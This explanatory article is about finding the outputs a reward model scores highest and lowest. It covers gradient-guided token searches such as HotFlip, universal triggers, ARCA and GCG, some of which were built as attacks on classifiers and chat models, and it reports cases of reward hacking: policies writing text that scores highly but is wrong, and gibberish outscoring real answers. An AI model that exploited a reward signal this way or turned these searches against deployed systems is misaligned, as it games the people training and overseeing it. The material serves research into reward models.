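# Finding the token sequences a reward model scores highest and lowest, and why trying them all is infeasible

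## Reward models and the search for their extreme responses

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score for the response. Developers train it to give higher scores to the responses people prefer, then use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Because the scores steer that training, researchers want to know which responses a given reward model scores highest and lowest. Some searches have found gibberish that scores higher than well-written answers. For responses longer than a word or two, there are far too many candidates to try them all, so nobody can be sure of having found the true extremes.

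### Training on pairs of responses

Most reward models begin as language models. A language model computes a long list of numbers at each position in a text and normally uses them to predict what comes next. To make a reward model, developers usually replace the prediction step with a small linear layer, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains in detail. This layer multiplies each number at the last position of the response by a weight and adds up the results to get the score.

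The training data are pairs. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. To turn such choices into scores, developers borrow a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every item has a positive strength p, and that a judge prefers a to b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). If each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, this becomes

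P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt, r(x, a) is the score of response a to that prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two responses have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a judge prefers a. A one-point lead raises this to 73%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) averaged over all pairs. When the chosen response leads by three points, this loss is about 0.05 and can't fall much further. If it trails by three points, the loss is about 3.05, and the update strongly raises its score relative to the rejected response's.

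Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt enters the formula. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x therefore leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. This doesn't affect a search over responses to one prompt, because their ranking stays the same. But a score of, say, +9 is meaningful only when compared with the score the same reward model gives an ordinary answer to the same prompt. Reward models also differ widely in scale. When Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on one question in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, the average score over the same set of one-token answers ranged from about −30 for one model to about +17 for another.

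In practice, the level of a reward model's scores for a prompt carries some information about quality, although the pairwise loss does nothing to put it there. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted from each score the average that the same reward model gave to a set of reference responses to that prompt, which left every ranking within a prompt intact. They then kept the top 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts. Human raters had judged this set less helpful than the set chosen by raw scores, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. This held for all six reward models in their main test, including three trained only on pairs.

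The other gap in the training, which matters more for extreme responses, is that the loss is averaged only over the pairs in the dataset. It has no term for a string unlike any in those pairs. The network still gives such a string a score, as it does any string, but no human choice supports that score.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how far reward models' scores can diverge outside the training data. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same data, varying only the random seeds. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out examples similar to the training data, with a standard deviation that never exceeded 1.2 percentage points. Each reward model then scored 16 responses written by a language model. Two reward models pretrained with different seeds gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue.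 These responses were still fluent, whereas strings of random symbols are much less like anything in the training data.

A reward model's scores depend partly on the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical preference data.

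The choice of training pairs affects a reward model's scores even for text that the data cover. Preferences can be circular, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a, and no set of scores can reproduce that. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the developers sampled for comparison.

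*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) already warned that learned models give meaningful predictions only on inputs like their training data, and said the problem was worse for reward models than for the agents that learn from them. In its Atari example, a new agent trained from scratch against a frozen reward model. Over time, the reward model's estimate of the agent's performance rose while the agent's actual game score collapsed.

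### Tokens and vocabulary

Language models, and the reward models built from them, process text as tokens. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can process, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2. Besides English, it includes pieces of computer code, emoji, stretches of blank space, words in other scripts, and control tokens that mark, for example, the start of a text. Each token has a number. Gemma 2 has two tokens for lower-case "love", numbers 2182 and 12870, which differ only in whether a space comes before the word. "LOVE" in capitals is another token.

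A program called a tokenizer turns text into these numbers. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes it, the method starts from single bytes, merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. To encode a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so a given text always produces the same sequence.

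Different token sequences can decode to the same text. The word "love" is one token, but four single-letter tokens in a row also decode to "love". *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) calls the sequence that the tokenizer produces canonical and all the others, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the text, non-canonical. A search that works directly on tokens can end at a sequence that no typed text would produce. If someone then converts that sequence to text and feeds it back in, the tokenizer may split it differently, and the score may change.

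### The search problem

For a prompt x, a vocabulary V and a length n, let Vⁿ stand for the set of all sequences of n tokens from V. The problem is to find

- the y in Vⁿ for which r(x, y) is highest, and
- the y in Vⁿ for which r(x, y) is lowest.

Christian and Kirk's team named the highest- and lowest-scoring sequences for a given prompt and reward model the optimal and pessimal sequences. Fixing the length n keeps the set of candidates finite. It also prevents length from affecting the comparison, since many reward models score longer responses higher regardless of quality. For n = 1 the set is the vocabulary, and Christian and colleagues scored all of it in 2025. They judged the same exhaustive approach computationally prohibitive for longer sequences. The definition does not require y to be grammatical, relevant to the prompt, or legible.

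Researchers look for the responses a reward model scores highest and lowest because developers use its scores to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to many prompts, and the reward model scores them. An optimiser then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so, usually with a KL penalty that discourages the policy from moving away from the model it started as.

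The top of the ranking therefore shows the direction in which training pushes, and the bottom shows what it pushes away from. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, makes this easy to see. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Take four responses with scores 2, 4, 4 and 6. The results are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, so training makes the last response more probable, makes the first less probable and leaves the middle two roughly where they were. (The constant C(x) drops out in the subtraction.)

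The highest-scoring responses matter more to the policy than the lowest-scoring ones. Training can push a policy away from a response only if the policy writes it, and it may never write a string of broken code that scores lowest. Christian and Kirk's team argued similarly that distinctions among high scores affect learning most. The lowest-scoring responses are more useful as evidence about the reward model itself. In the team's search of one-token answers to an innocuous question, these responses included words for minority groups. The team suspects that such words had appeared mostly in the rejected, unsafe responses of the training pairs.

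### Three questions that need separate answers

It is easy to slide from "this reward model gives nonsense a high score" to "this reward model is bad" or "a chatbot trained on it will talk nonsense". Neither follows directly, because there are three things one might want to know:

- Which responses does the reward model score highest among ordinary answers, of the kind a person or a chatbot would write?
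- Which does it score highest among all possible strings of tokens?
- What will a language model produce after training on its scores?

Benchmarks test reward models on ordinary answers. RewardBench, the best known, presents responses to the same prompt and counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the one people preferred. This is a fair test of ranking on those responses, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that it can mislead about training, because the reward model then scores only the policy's own outputs, which may be quite different from the benchmark's.

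A good benchmark result is also very weak evidence of how a reward model scores all possible strings. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined a reward model that had come first on RewardBench 2, the benchmark's successor. Answers written by OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average and random strings of tokens scored −3.4, but a search guided by the scores found gibberish that averaged 43.8. Testing only random strings would have shown that the model handles typical nonsense well, but would have missed these exceptions. The search problem concerns the maximum score over all strings, and an average puts no limit on that maximum.

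A trained policy may not write the responses a reward model scores highest, because it does not search all strings. It begins as a language model that produces fluent text, and training can only reinforce what it happens to sample. However, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how, as training goes on, the policy's responses come to differ from those the reward model learned from, which makes the scores less trustworthy and easier to exploit.

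In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, with a token search and, separately, with policy training. Policies trained on these scores for competition mathematics wrote natural-looking text that scored above 0.9 out of 1, but they got fewer than 4% of the answers right. For one of the reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the token search produced strings that lowered its scores instead of raising them. A policy trained on that model still exploited it by writing so little that there was hardly anything to mark as wrong.

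Conversely, a reward model's highest-scoring sequences may be absurd but so unlike anything the policy would write that training never comes near them. Christian and Kirk's team did not rule this out for their own results, noting that it was unclear how the behaviour they had found would interact with the starting language model and the KL penalty.

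## 2018 to 2024: searching over tokens with gradients

Researchers developed methods to search for extreme token sequences on other kinds of model before anyone tried this on reward models. Some wanted text that a classifier would misclassify, and others wanted a prompt that would make a language model state a fact. In both cases a network turned text into a number, and the researchers looked for text that made the number as high or as low as possible. Their methods also work on reward models because they need only the number and its gradient.

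A gradient gives the rate at which a network's output would rise if an input number rose slightly, separately for each input number. With an image, a search can repeatedly change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the output. This doesn't work with text, because the vocabulary has no token a small step from "love" towards "hope". The methods in this section therefore use the gradient to predict which whole-token replacements will help.

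### HotFlip and the first-order estimate

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) searched for small spelling changes that would make a classifier assign the wrong topic to a news article. The classifier processed text character by character and sorted articles into world news, sports, business, or science and technology. In one case, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed its prediction for an article about Soweto from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

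To find such a change, HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible change using one forward pass (one run of the network) and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Trying them all would take a separate forward pass for each change.

The same estimate works for tokens. A language model begins by looking up each token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers, often several thousand long, that represents the token inside the network. Let e be the embedding of the current token at some position, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and f the score as a function of that one embedding, while all the other tokens stay as they are. Then

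f(e′) ≈ f(e) + ∇f(e) · (e′ − e).

Here ∇f(e) is the gradient at the current token. The dot product multiplies each slope by the change in the matching number and adds the results. This is a first-order estimate, which assumes the slopes stay the same all the way from e to e′. The terms f(e) and ∇f(e) · e are the same for every candidate, so the ranking of replacements depends only on ∇f(e) · e′. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, and one matrix multiplication then gives the estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

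Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote this estimate with one-hot vectors, which have an entry for each item in the alphabet or vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen item and 0 everywhere else. Changing a to b lowers a's entry by 1 and raises b's entry by 1, so the estimated change is the slope for b minus the slope for a. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a search for tokens that language models handle badly, treats one-hot gradients and embedding gradients as different bases for the estimate. For a linear embedding table they give the same ranking, because multiplying a one-hot vector by the table yields the token's embedding, so by the chain rule the slope for b is ∇f(e) · e_b.

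To combine several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the best few partial results at each step and extends each of them. Each change alters the gradient, so HotFlip recomputes it. With a beam of width b and r changes, this takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Scoring every possible change exactly would take b × r × L × |V| forward passes for a text of L characters and an alphabet of |V|. For a beam of 10, ten changes, 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, HotFlip needs about 100 forward and 100 backward passes, while exact scoring needs 1.4 million forward passes.

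The beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when the researchers counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. A greedy search, which keeps a single result at each step, did less well. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested word replacements, which they required to preserve the meaning of a sentence. They found successful replacements of one or two words for only 2% of the sentences that a sentiment classifier had got right. A search for a reward model's extreme responses doesn't have to preserve meaning, so it has far more freedom.

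### Why the estimate needs checking

A slope measured at one token may be a poor guide to the score at another. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, whose embeddings are the single numbers 0, 1 and 3, and the score is f(x) = 2x − x². The slope is 2 − 2x. Starting from the token at 0, where the score is 0 and the slope is 2, the estimates are:

| Replacement | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|
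| token at 1 | 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 |
| token at 3 | 0 + 2 × 3 = 6 | −3 |

The estimate ranks 3 first, although 3 has the lowest score and 1 has the highest. A search that followed the estimate would move to 3. The slope there is −4, so the estimates become 5 for the token at 1 and 9 for the token at 0. The search would then return to 0, and would keep alternating between 0 and 3 without ever trying 1.

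The solution is to use the estimate to draw up a shortlist, then run the network on each token in it. If both replacements are on the shortlist, their true scores of 1 and −3 show which is better. If there is room for only one, the shortlist contains just the token at 3. Exact scoring would then show that the estimate was wrong but wouldn't find the better token, so the length of the shortlist matters too. *GlitchMiner* points out that the estimate is most accurate close to the current token, and criticises HotFlip for testing only one candidate per step.

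Researchers still use the estimate without any search. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies it to a reward model to work out how much each token in a response contributed to the score. Replacing the tokens one at a time with a neutral baseline would take one forward pass per token, while the estimate covers all of them with one backward pass. As in the toy example, the estimate could be wrong if the baseline's embedding is far from the token's.

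### Shortlists with exact scores

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings that would cause a chosen error when placed in front of any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, so that each replacement token had to help across the batch. For a classifier of film reviews, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them.

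The search began with "the the the". For each position it ranked the whole vocabulary by the first-order estimate, measured the actual loss for each of the top 20 tokens, and kept the best. The researchers found that testing several candidates greatly improved the results. They also tried taking a small step along the gradient and moving to the nearest token, but this converged more slowly. For language models, they decoded and retokenized the string after each replacement to keep the sequence canonical, which rarely affected the search with strings of three to six tokens.

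*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same technique for a more benign purpose: to find out what facts and skills a language model had picked up before anyone trained it for a particular task. The researchers searched for extra words that would lead BERT and RoBERTa, two models that learn by filling in missing words, to fill a blank correctly. To classify film reviews with RoBERTa, the search added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" before the blank. The model then classified 91% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85% for a prompt the researchers had written, "this movie was". On a test of factual knowledge, BERT gave the right answer 43% of the time with prompts from the search and 34% with the best earlier single prompts.

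AutoPrompt chose its shortlist of tokens using one batch of examples and rescored them on another, which guards against tokens that happen to suit a few examples. It returned the prompt that scored best on held-out data during the search, rather than the last one. Shin and colleagues wrote that each step takes roughly one forward and one backward pass to shortlist k tokens, then k forward passes to score them. The exact scoring therefore takes most of the time. They described the search as "sometimes brittle" because it makes greedy choices in a very large space.

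In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), Jones, Dragan and colleagues searched for a prompt and the model's answer to it at the same time. An auditor might want to find a French prompt that a model completes in English, without knowing in advance what the English will be. They maximised a measure of the wanted behaviour plus a weight times the log-probability that the model gives the answer.

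The ordinary estimate fails on this problem because, in a language model, the gradient at an answer token reflects how that token affects the probability of later tokens, but not how probable the token itself was given the earlier ones. At the last token of the answer, the gradient of the log-probability is therefore zero. Jones and colleagues' method, ARCA, computes the missing part exactly, since one forward pass gives the probability of every possible next token. It computes a first-order estimate of the rest by averaging the gradients at 32 randomly chosen tokens instead of using the gradient at the current one.

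Averaging helps in the three-token example above. The slopes at 0, 1 and 3 are 2, 0 and −4. Their average, −2/3, correctly ranks 1 above 3 but wrongly ranks 0 above 1, so the candidates still need exact scores. ARCA computes exact scores for the 32 candidates that the average ranks highest.

In one test, the researchers chose toxic phrases three tokens long and looked for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with them. ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29%, and a method based on relaxation, which replaces each token with a mixture of tokens, 4%. These rates exclude phrases for which no run of any method found a prompt. Some of those phrases may have no prompt that produces them, but we can't tell from a failed search whether a prompt doesn't exist or is just hard to find.

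Jones and colleagues also ran into a problem that recurs with reward models. They first included a neural toxicity classifier in the quantity to maximise, but the search found text that fooled the classifier without showing the behaviour they were looking for. They replaced the classifier with a cruder measure that scores each token's toxicity separately and adds up the scores, which left the search fewer errors to exploit.

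### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, in 2023 as an attack on chat models, and others soon put it to different uses. It combines the shortlist from the first-order estimate with random sampling across all positions. The user sets four numbers: the length of the sequence n, the shortlist size k, the number of candidates per step B, and the number of steps T. To look for a high score, the search goes as follows:

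1. Start from any sequence of n tokens, such as random tokens or one token repeated.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and estimate the effect of putting each token in the vocabulary at each position.
3. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the highest estimates.
4. Make B candidates. Each is a copy of the current sequence in which a random token from the shortlist replaces the token at one randomly chosen position.
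5. Run a forward pass on each candidate to get its exact score.
6. Make the highest-scoring candidate the current sequence, and go back to step 2 until T steps are complete.

To look for a low score, the search takes the lowest estimates in step 3 and the lowest score in step 6. The method only swaps tokens, so the sequence length never changes. "Coordinate" means changing one position at a time, and "greedy" means taking the best candidate at each step, regardless of what that choice might rule out later.

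The search takes about T × B forward passes and T backward passes. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), a study of how language models respond to gibberish prompts, uses sequences of 20 tokens, with k and B both 256 and T equal to 1,000, which comes to 256,000 forward passes. A larger vocabulary adds little computation, because it affects only the matrix multiplication in step 2. However, each step examines very few of the possible swaps. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000, a 20-token sequence has about 2.56 million single-token swaps. The shortlists keep 5,120 of them, or 0.2%, and the search scores up to 256 of those.

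GCG can maximise any number a network computes from text, if the user has the network's weights and can run the backward pass. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) runs GCG for 3,000 steps and compares it with other methods for finding a prompt that would produce a given picture. Christian and colleagues adapted GCG to reward models in 2025.

In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) used an extended version of this search to find text that strongly activates a single neuron, one of the small units inside a language model. One neuron responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". They found that it also responded to the misspelling "exmaple", and that combinations such as "ie for example" activated it strongly. Such strings are very rare in ordinary text, so someone looking through a large collection of documents would probably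 miss them.

Thompson and colleagues explain that this kind of search tends to produce gibberish because fluent text is a tiny part of all possible text and the plain method does nothing to favour it. They therefore subtracted a penalty for text that a language model rates as improbable, and varied its size. When they searched for 12-token strings after which the model would predict "dog", the search could raise the score only by making the text less fluent. The most fluent result they list, "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a", scored −1.58, which means that the model still rated another word as more likely. The highest-scoring result, at 4.62, began "canine reading Bh triv" and continued with punctuation.

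### Local optima

Even with exact scoring, a search that changes one token at a time can get stuck. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and sequences of length two, with these scores:

- AA scores 2.
- AB and BA score 1.
- BB scores 5.

Swapping one token in AA gives AB or BA, which both score lower. AA is therefore a local optimum, and a search that moves only when the score improves stays there and never reaches BB, which scores higher.

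The version of GCG in *Talking Nonsense* moves to the best new candidate even if the current sequence scored higher. This helps in the example here. If every candidate changes a token, the search has to step down to AB or BA, and the best swap from there leads to BB. But the search can fail when the best sequence is three swaps away instead of two. Suppose AAA scores 2, any three-token sequence with one B scores 1, any with two Bs scores 0, and BBB scores 5. The search steps down from AAA to a sequence with one B, but the best swap from there leads back to AAA, and the search can repeat this loop until its steps run out. Christian and colleagues found the original GCG prone to loops when they searched for sequences of two to five tokens.

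Thompson and colleagues reported that GCG and their extension of it "frequently get stuck" in local optima. To measure how much the starting point matters, they ran their extended search 60 times on the "for example" neuron, each time from different random tokens. The highest activation found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so someone who ran the search only once could have mistaken 2.4 for a value near the maximum.

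Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) found something similar in *ADAPT* when they used GCG to search for text that activates particular internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. GCG's success depended heavily on the starting string, and sequences optimised side by side often ended with very different results.

Wallace and colleagues had found the opposite with their triggers, where every restart ended at a similar loss. They took this to mean that many different triggers work, in which case it doesn't matter much which one a search finds. But similar losses across restarts are weak evidence that a search has found the highest score, because every run may have missed the same rare sequence.

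GCG scores actual token sequences, so the true maximum is at least as high as the best score it finds, but the search doesn't show how much higher it might be. The final sequence may not even be a local optimum, because GCG scores only a sample of the neighbouring sequences. Checking every single-token swap of one 20-token sequence would take about 2.56 million forward passes with Llama 3's vocabulary, ten times as many as the whole search in *Talking Nonsense*.

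### Restarts, buffers and larger swaps

The simplest remedy is to repeat the search from different starting points. In the two-token example, three of the four possible starting points lead to BB, so the chance that ten random starts all miss it is about one in a million. Restarts help much less when few starting points lead to the best sequence. If only one in a million does, 60 random starts have a 0.006% chance of finding that sequence, and the people running the search don't know the true proportion.

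Thompson and colleagues used a partial restart. Their method works on eight sequences at once, each with a different penalty for text that isn't fluent. Every 30 steps it picks one of the penalties at random, keeps the sequence that does best under it and discards the other seven. The results get worse at first, but within ten steps they are usually better than before. This preserves some of the progress, although the new sequences all come from the one that was kept and may stay close to it.

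A buffer keeps several sequences instead of one, as HotFlip's beam search does. In the two-token example, a buffer of two can hold both AA and AB, and the next step finds BB. The three-token example needs a buffer of five, because AAA and the three sequences with one B fill the first four places, and the fifth must hold a sequence with two Bs, which is one swap away from BBB. Real vocabularies make this much harder, because a good sequence may have thousands of near-copies that score almost as well and fill the buffer. Wallace and colleagues found that a larger beam made little or no difference with classifiers but substantially improved their attacks on models that answer questions about a passage.

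To keep near-copies of one successful sequence from crowding out the rest, Cardoso and colleagues divided their sequences into three groups and reserved places for the best of each. They also drew some replacement tokens from the language model's own predictions instead of the gradient shortlist. Their method consistently outperformed GCG on the Gemma features. The groups make the search more likely to explore different regions, but they can't help if all of them start far from the best sequence.

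The third remedy is to change two or more tokens at once. A double swap goes from AA to BB directly, without passing through a lower score. But a sequence of 20 tokens has 190 pairs of positions, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 each pair allows about 16 billion replacements, or roughly 3 trillion double swaps in total. A search can score only a tiny fraction of them, so it needs a way to pick out the promising ones.

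The first-order estimate is little help with this, because it predicts the effect of a double swap by adding its predictions for the two single swaps. Even if it correctly predicted that each single swap from AA lowers the score by 1, it would put BB at 0, when the true score is 5. HotFlip did make many changes at once when generating examples to train a classifier on, applying all the top-ranked ones after a single backward pass. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this for speed, and went back to the slower beam search, a stronger attack, to test the trained classifier.

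## 2025: scoring every one-token response

Scoring every one-token response is certain to find the highest and lowest scores, unlike a gradient-guided search. Christian (2025) and four co-authors did this for ten reward models. They took the idea from a 2014 blog post by the programmer Bruce Dawson about testing mathematical functions on a computer. A function of one 32-bit number has only about four billion possible inputs, so Dawson advised testing them all.

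### Ten reward models and three questions

The team chose the models from the RewardBench leaderboard of 14 January 2025. Nine were in the top twenty, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The largest had 27 billion. Four have Gemma 2 as their base model (the language model the developer started from), and six have a version of Llama 3.

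The main prompt, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", makes a one-word answer reasonable and calls for a positive one. The team also tried "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". Scoring each token takes a separate forward pass, so one prompt takes about 1.8 million passes across the ten models in total. The team then sorted each model's tokens by score.

### What came top and bottom

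The team reported two of the models in most detail, one built on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and one on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The same developer made both and used the same preference data. These are their results for "greatest":

| | Gemma 2B model | Llama 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | "LOVE", 4.594 | "freedom", 3.359 |
| Other words near the top | "felicity", "sonder", "Wonder", "HOPE" | "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" |
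| Average score | −5.279 | −6.777 |
| Lowest score | three tokens at −9.625 | ".assertFalse", −11.438 |

(The averages cover only tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share.)

The Gemma model's top 22 tokens are variants of only nine words, with or without capitals and a leading space. One of the nine is "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The model also scored "miraculous" slightly higher than "miracle", although only the noun fits the question. Capitals made a large difference in the Llama model, which scored "LOVE" at 3.250 and "love" at 2.281. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means a 72% chance that a judge prefers "LOVE".

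The tokens that the Gemma model scores lowest are mostly words for killing and sexual violence, racial and homophobic slurs, and swear words. "Ransomware" and, more oddly, "pathologist" are also among the bottom 22. For the Llama model, 18 of the bottom 22 are fragments of computer code or rows of symbols, such as "_headers" and ".startsWith". The other four are a word for sexual violence, "jihadists" and two words for gay people.

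Christian's team suggested that the Gemma model's lowest-scoring tokens reflect training for harmlessness and the Llama model's reflect training for helpfulness. But both models learned from the same preference data, so differences in the data can't explain the contrast. Part of the contrast comes from the models' different vocabularies. When the team ranked only the tokens that Gemma and Llama share, just 8 of the Llama model's 20 lowest were code and symbols, and most of the rest were words for violence, disease and groups of people. Some of the contrast remained, because the Gemma model's 20 lowest were still all words.

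Eight of the ten models gave their highest score to "LOVE" or "Love". The exceptions were the "freedom" model and a Llama-based model from the company Skywork, which ranked "LIFE" first and "disputed" third. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same developer as the two in the table gave its second-highest score to the control token that marks the end of a text, which amounts to an empty answer. Its top 20 also included "InterruptedException", the name of an error in the Java programming language. The model in second place on RewardBench had "airlines" and "semesters" among its 20 lowest-scoring tokens.

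### Rounding and ties

These rankings are only approximate. The models appear to have computed the scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning. It keeps eight significant binary digits, so its values are 1/64 apart between 2 and 4, 1/32 apart between 4 and 8, and 1/16 apart between 8 and 16. Every score printed for the two models fits this spacing. For example, the ".assertFalse" score is −11 7/16.

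A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, so if this inference is right, some tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000 or 256,000 must share a score. Seven of the Llama model's 22 lowest tokens score −10.750. At the top of the Gemma model's list, the two "LOVE" tokens are one rounding step apart, at 4.594 and 4.562, and more precise arithmetic might reverse their order. So the exhaustive search can't reliably rank tokens whose scores are this close. The broad pattern isn't affected, since more than 14 points separate "LOVE" from the bottom of the list.

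### A long tail of high scores

In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher. Skewness measures this asymmetry. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive when the longer tail is on the high side. Across the models, it ranged from 0.07 (almost symmetric) to 1.76. In the Gemma 2B model, "LOVE" scored about seven standard deviations above the average, while the lowest score was only about three below it.

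The tail may be on the high side because few tokens answer the question at all. Most of a vocabulary consists of word fragments, code and words that make no sense as the greatest thing ever, and a reward model probably gives these similar scores. The tail was also on the high side when the question used "best" or "worst" instead of "greatest", which fits this explanation.

### How far the models agree

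To compare two rankings, the team used Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that the two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was positive for every pair of models but varied widely. Models tended to agree more when they had the same base model, the same developer or a similar number of parameters.

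To see which of these factors mattered most, the team put them into one regression with a fourth, how close two models were on the RewardBench leaderboard. Leaderboard closeness and the base model together explained 80% of the variance, and leaderboard closeness accounted for nearly all of that.

Much of this fit could come from comparing models with themselves, if the flattened correlation matrix that the team entered into the regression included those comparisons. A model's ranking correlates perfectly with itself, and the measure of leaderboard closeness, 1 / (1 + the difference in rank), equals 1 when a model is compared with itself and is at most 0.5 for two different models. The base model's role has better support, because the team later tested it directly by training its own reward models.

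### Positive and negative words

To see how scores depend on emotional tone, the team used two dictionaries compiled by experts. One labels words positive or negative, and the other, AFINN-111, rates them from −5 to 5. With "greatest", more positive words scored higher, as they should. The team fitted separate lines to the positive and negative words. The slope was steeper for the positive words, so a one-point difference in rating changed the score more among them than among the negative words. Eight of the ten models showed this for "greatest" and nine for "best".

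With "worst", negative words scored higher, and the slope was now steeper, on average, for negative words. Only five models showed this reversal, so it is less dependable than the original effect.

Christian's team compared this with an experiment on human choice. Given a bland holiday and one with many strong points and many drawbacks, people tend to pick the second when asked which they prefer, and also when asked which to cancel, because the question directs their attention to the good or the bad features. The team suggested that something similar may happen when developers collect preference data. Because raters say only which response is better, reward models may be less sensitive to differences among bad responses, where safety training needs that sensitivity.

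This is a hypothesis about the raters, and the token scores don't test it. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only which response was chosen, so the wording matters only if raters would make different choices when asked for the worse response. Where the slopes reversed under "worst", a fixed insensitivity to negative words can't be the whole explanation. Models may make finer distinctions among words that suit the question.

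Many tokens, such as code fragments, scored badly as answers to both "best" and "worst". A few scored well on both, including "sonder", the non-committal "depends" and the near-refusal "impossible".

### Frequent words

Christian's team also tested whether common English words score higher than rare ones. They related each word's score to the logarithm of its frequency in a large collection of British writing and speech. Positive words are more common than negative ones in English, which could produce such a link by itself, so they repeated the analysis while controlling for emotional tone. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, in which more frequent words scored significantly higher:

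| Prompt | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| "best" | 10 | 2 |
| "greatest" | 8 | 5 |
| "worst" | 7 | 8 |

The team pointed out that the control didn't eliminate the effect and strengthened it for "worst". For "best", though, the effect disappeared in eight of the ten models, so much of it seems to come from positive words being common. The control may also have weakened the test if it limited the analysis to words in the emotion dictionary. The evidence for a preference for frequent words is therefore good for "worst" and mixed for the other two prompts.

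The team likened the effect to mere exposure, the tendency in psychology for people to come to like what they encounter often. They suggested that it comes from the base model, which learned to predict common words. It could also come from the human choices used to train the reward model. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that found preference data favour familiar text, a tendency known as typicality bias. A reward model that learned this bias from its raters would score frequent words higher even if the base model contributed nothing.

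*One Bias After Another* (2026) looks for a related effect in longer responses. The researchers compared each response's probability under one language model with its average over several, then checked whether this relative probability correlated with reward models' scores. Using the average corrects for text that is likely under every language model, so the test detects the style of a particular model family rather than how common the text is. They found a correlation for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Text from these families is common in widely used preference data, and the paper suggests that reward models may have learned to reward their recognisable styles.

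### Words for groups of people

Ordinary words for minority groups appeared at the bottom of both models' lists, next to slurs and words for atrocities. They also ranked low when the team added each token's scores for "best" and "worst", which should cancel out much of the effect of a word being pleasant or unpleasant. In the Gemma 2B model, 14 of the 20 tokens with the lowest totals were ordinary words for ethnic, national, religious or sexual groups. These included words for white people and Germans, so the low scores weren't confined to minorities.

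Developers might want some of this, since an answer that names a people as the worst thing ever is bigoted, and one that names a people as the greatest thing ever can be too. But that wouldn't justify ranking such words below most nonsense. The team also compared the models' rankings with those of volunteers on a website, who placed the term "Black people" far higher than the models did.

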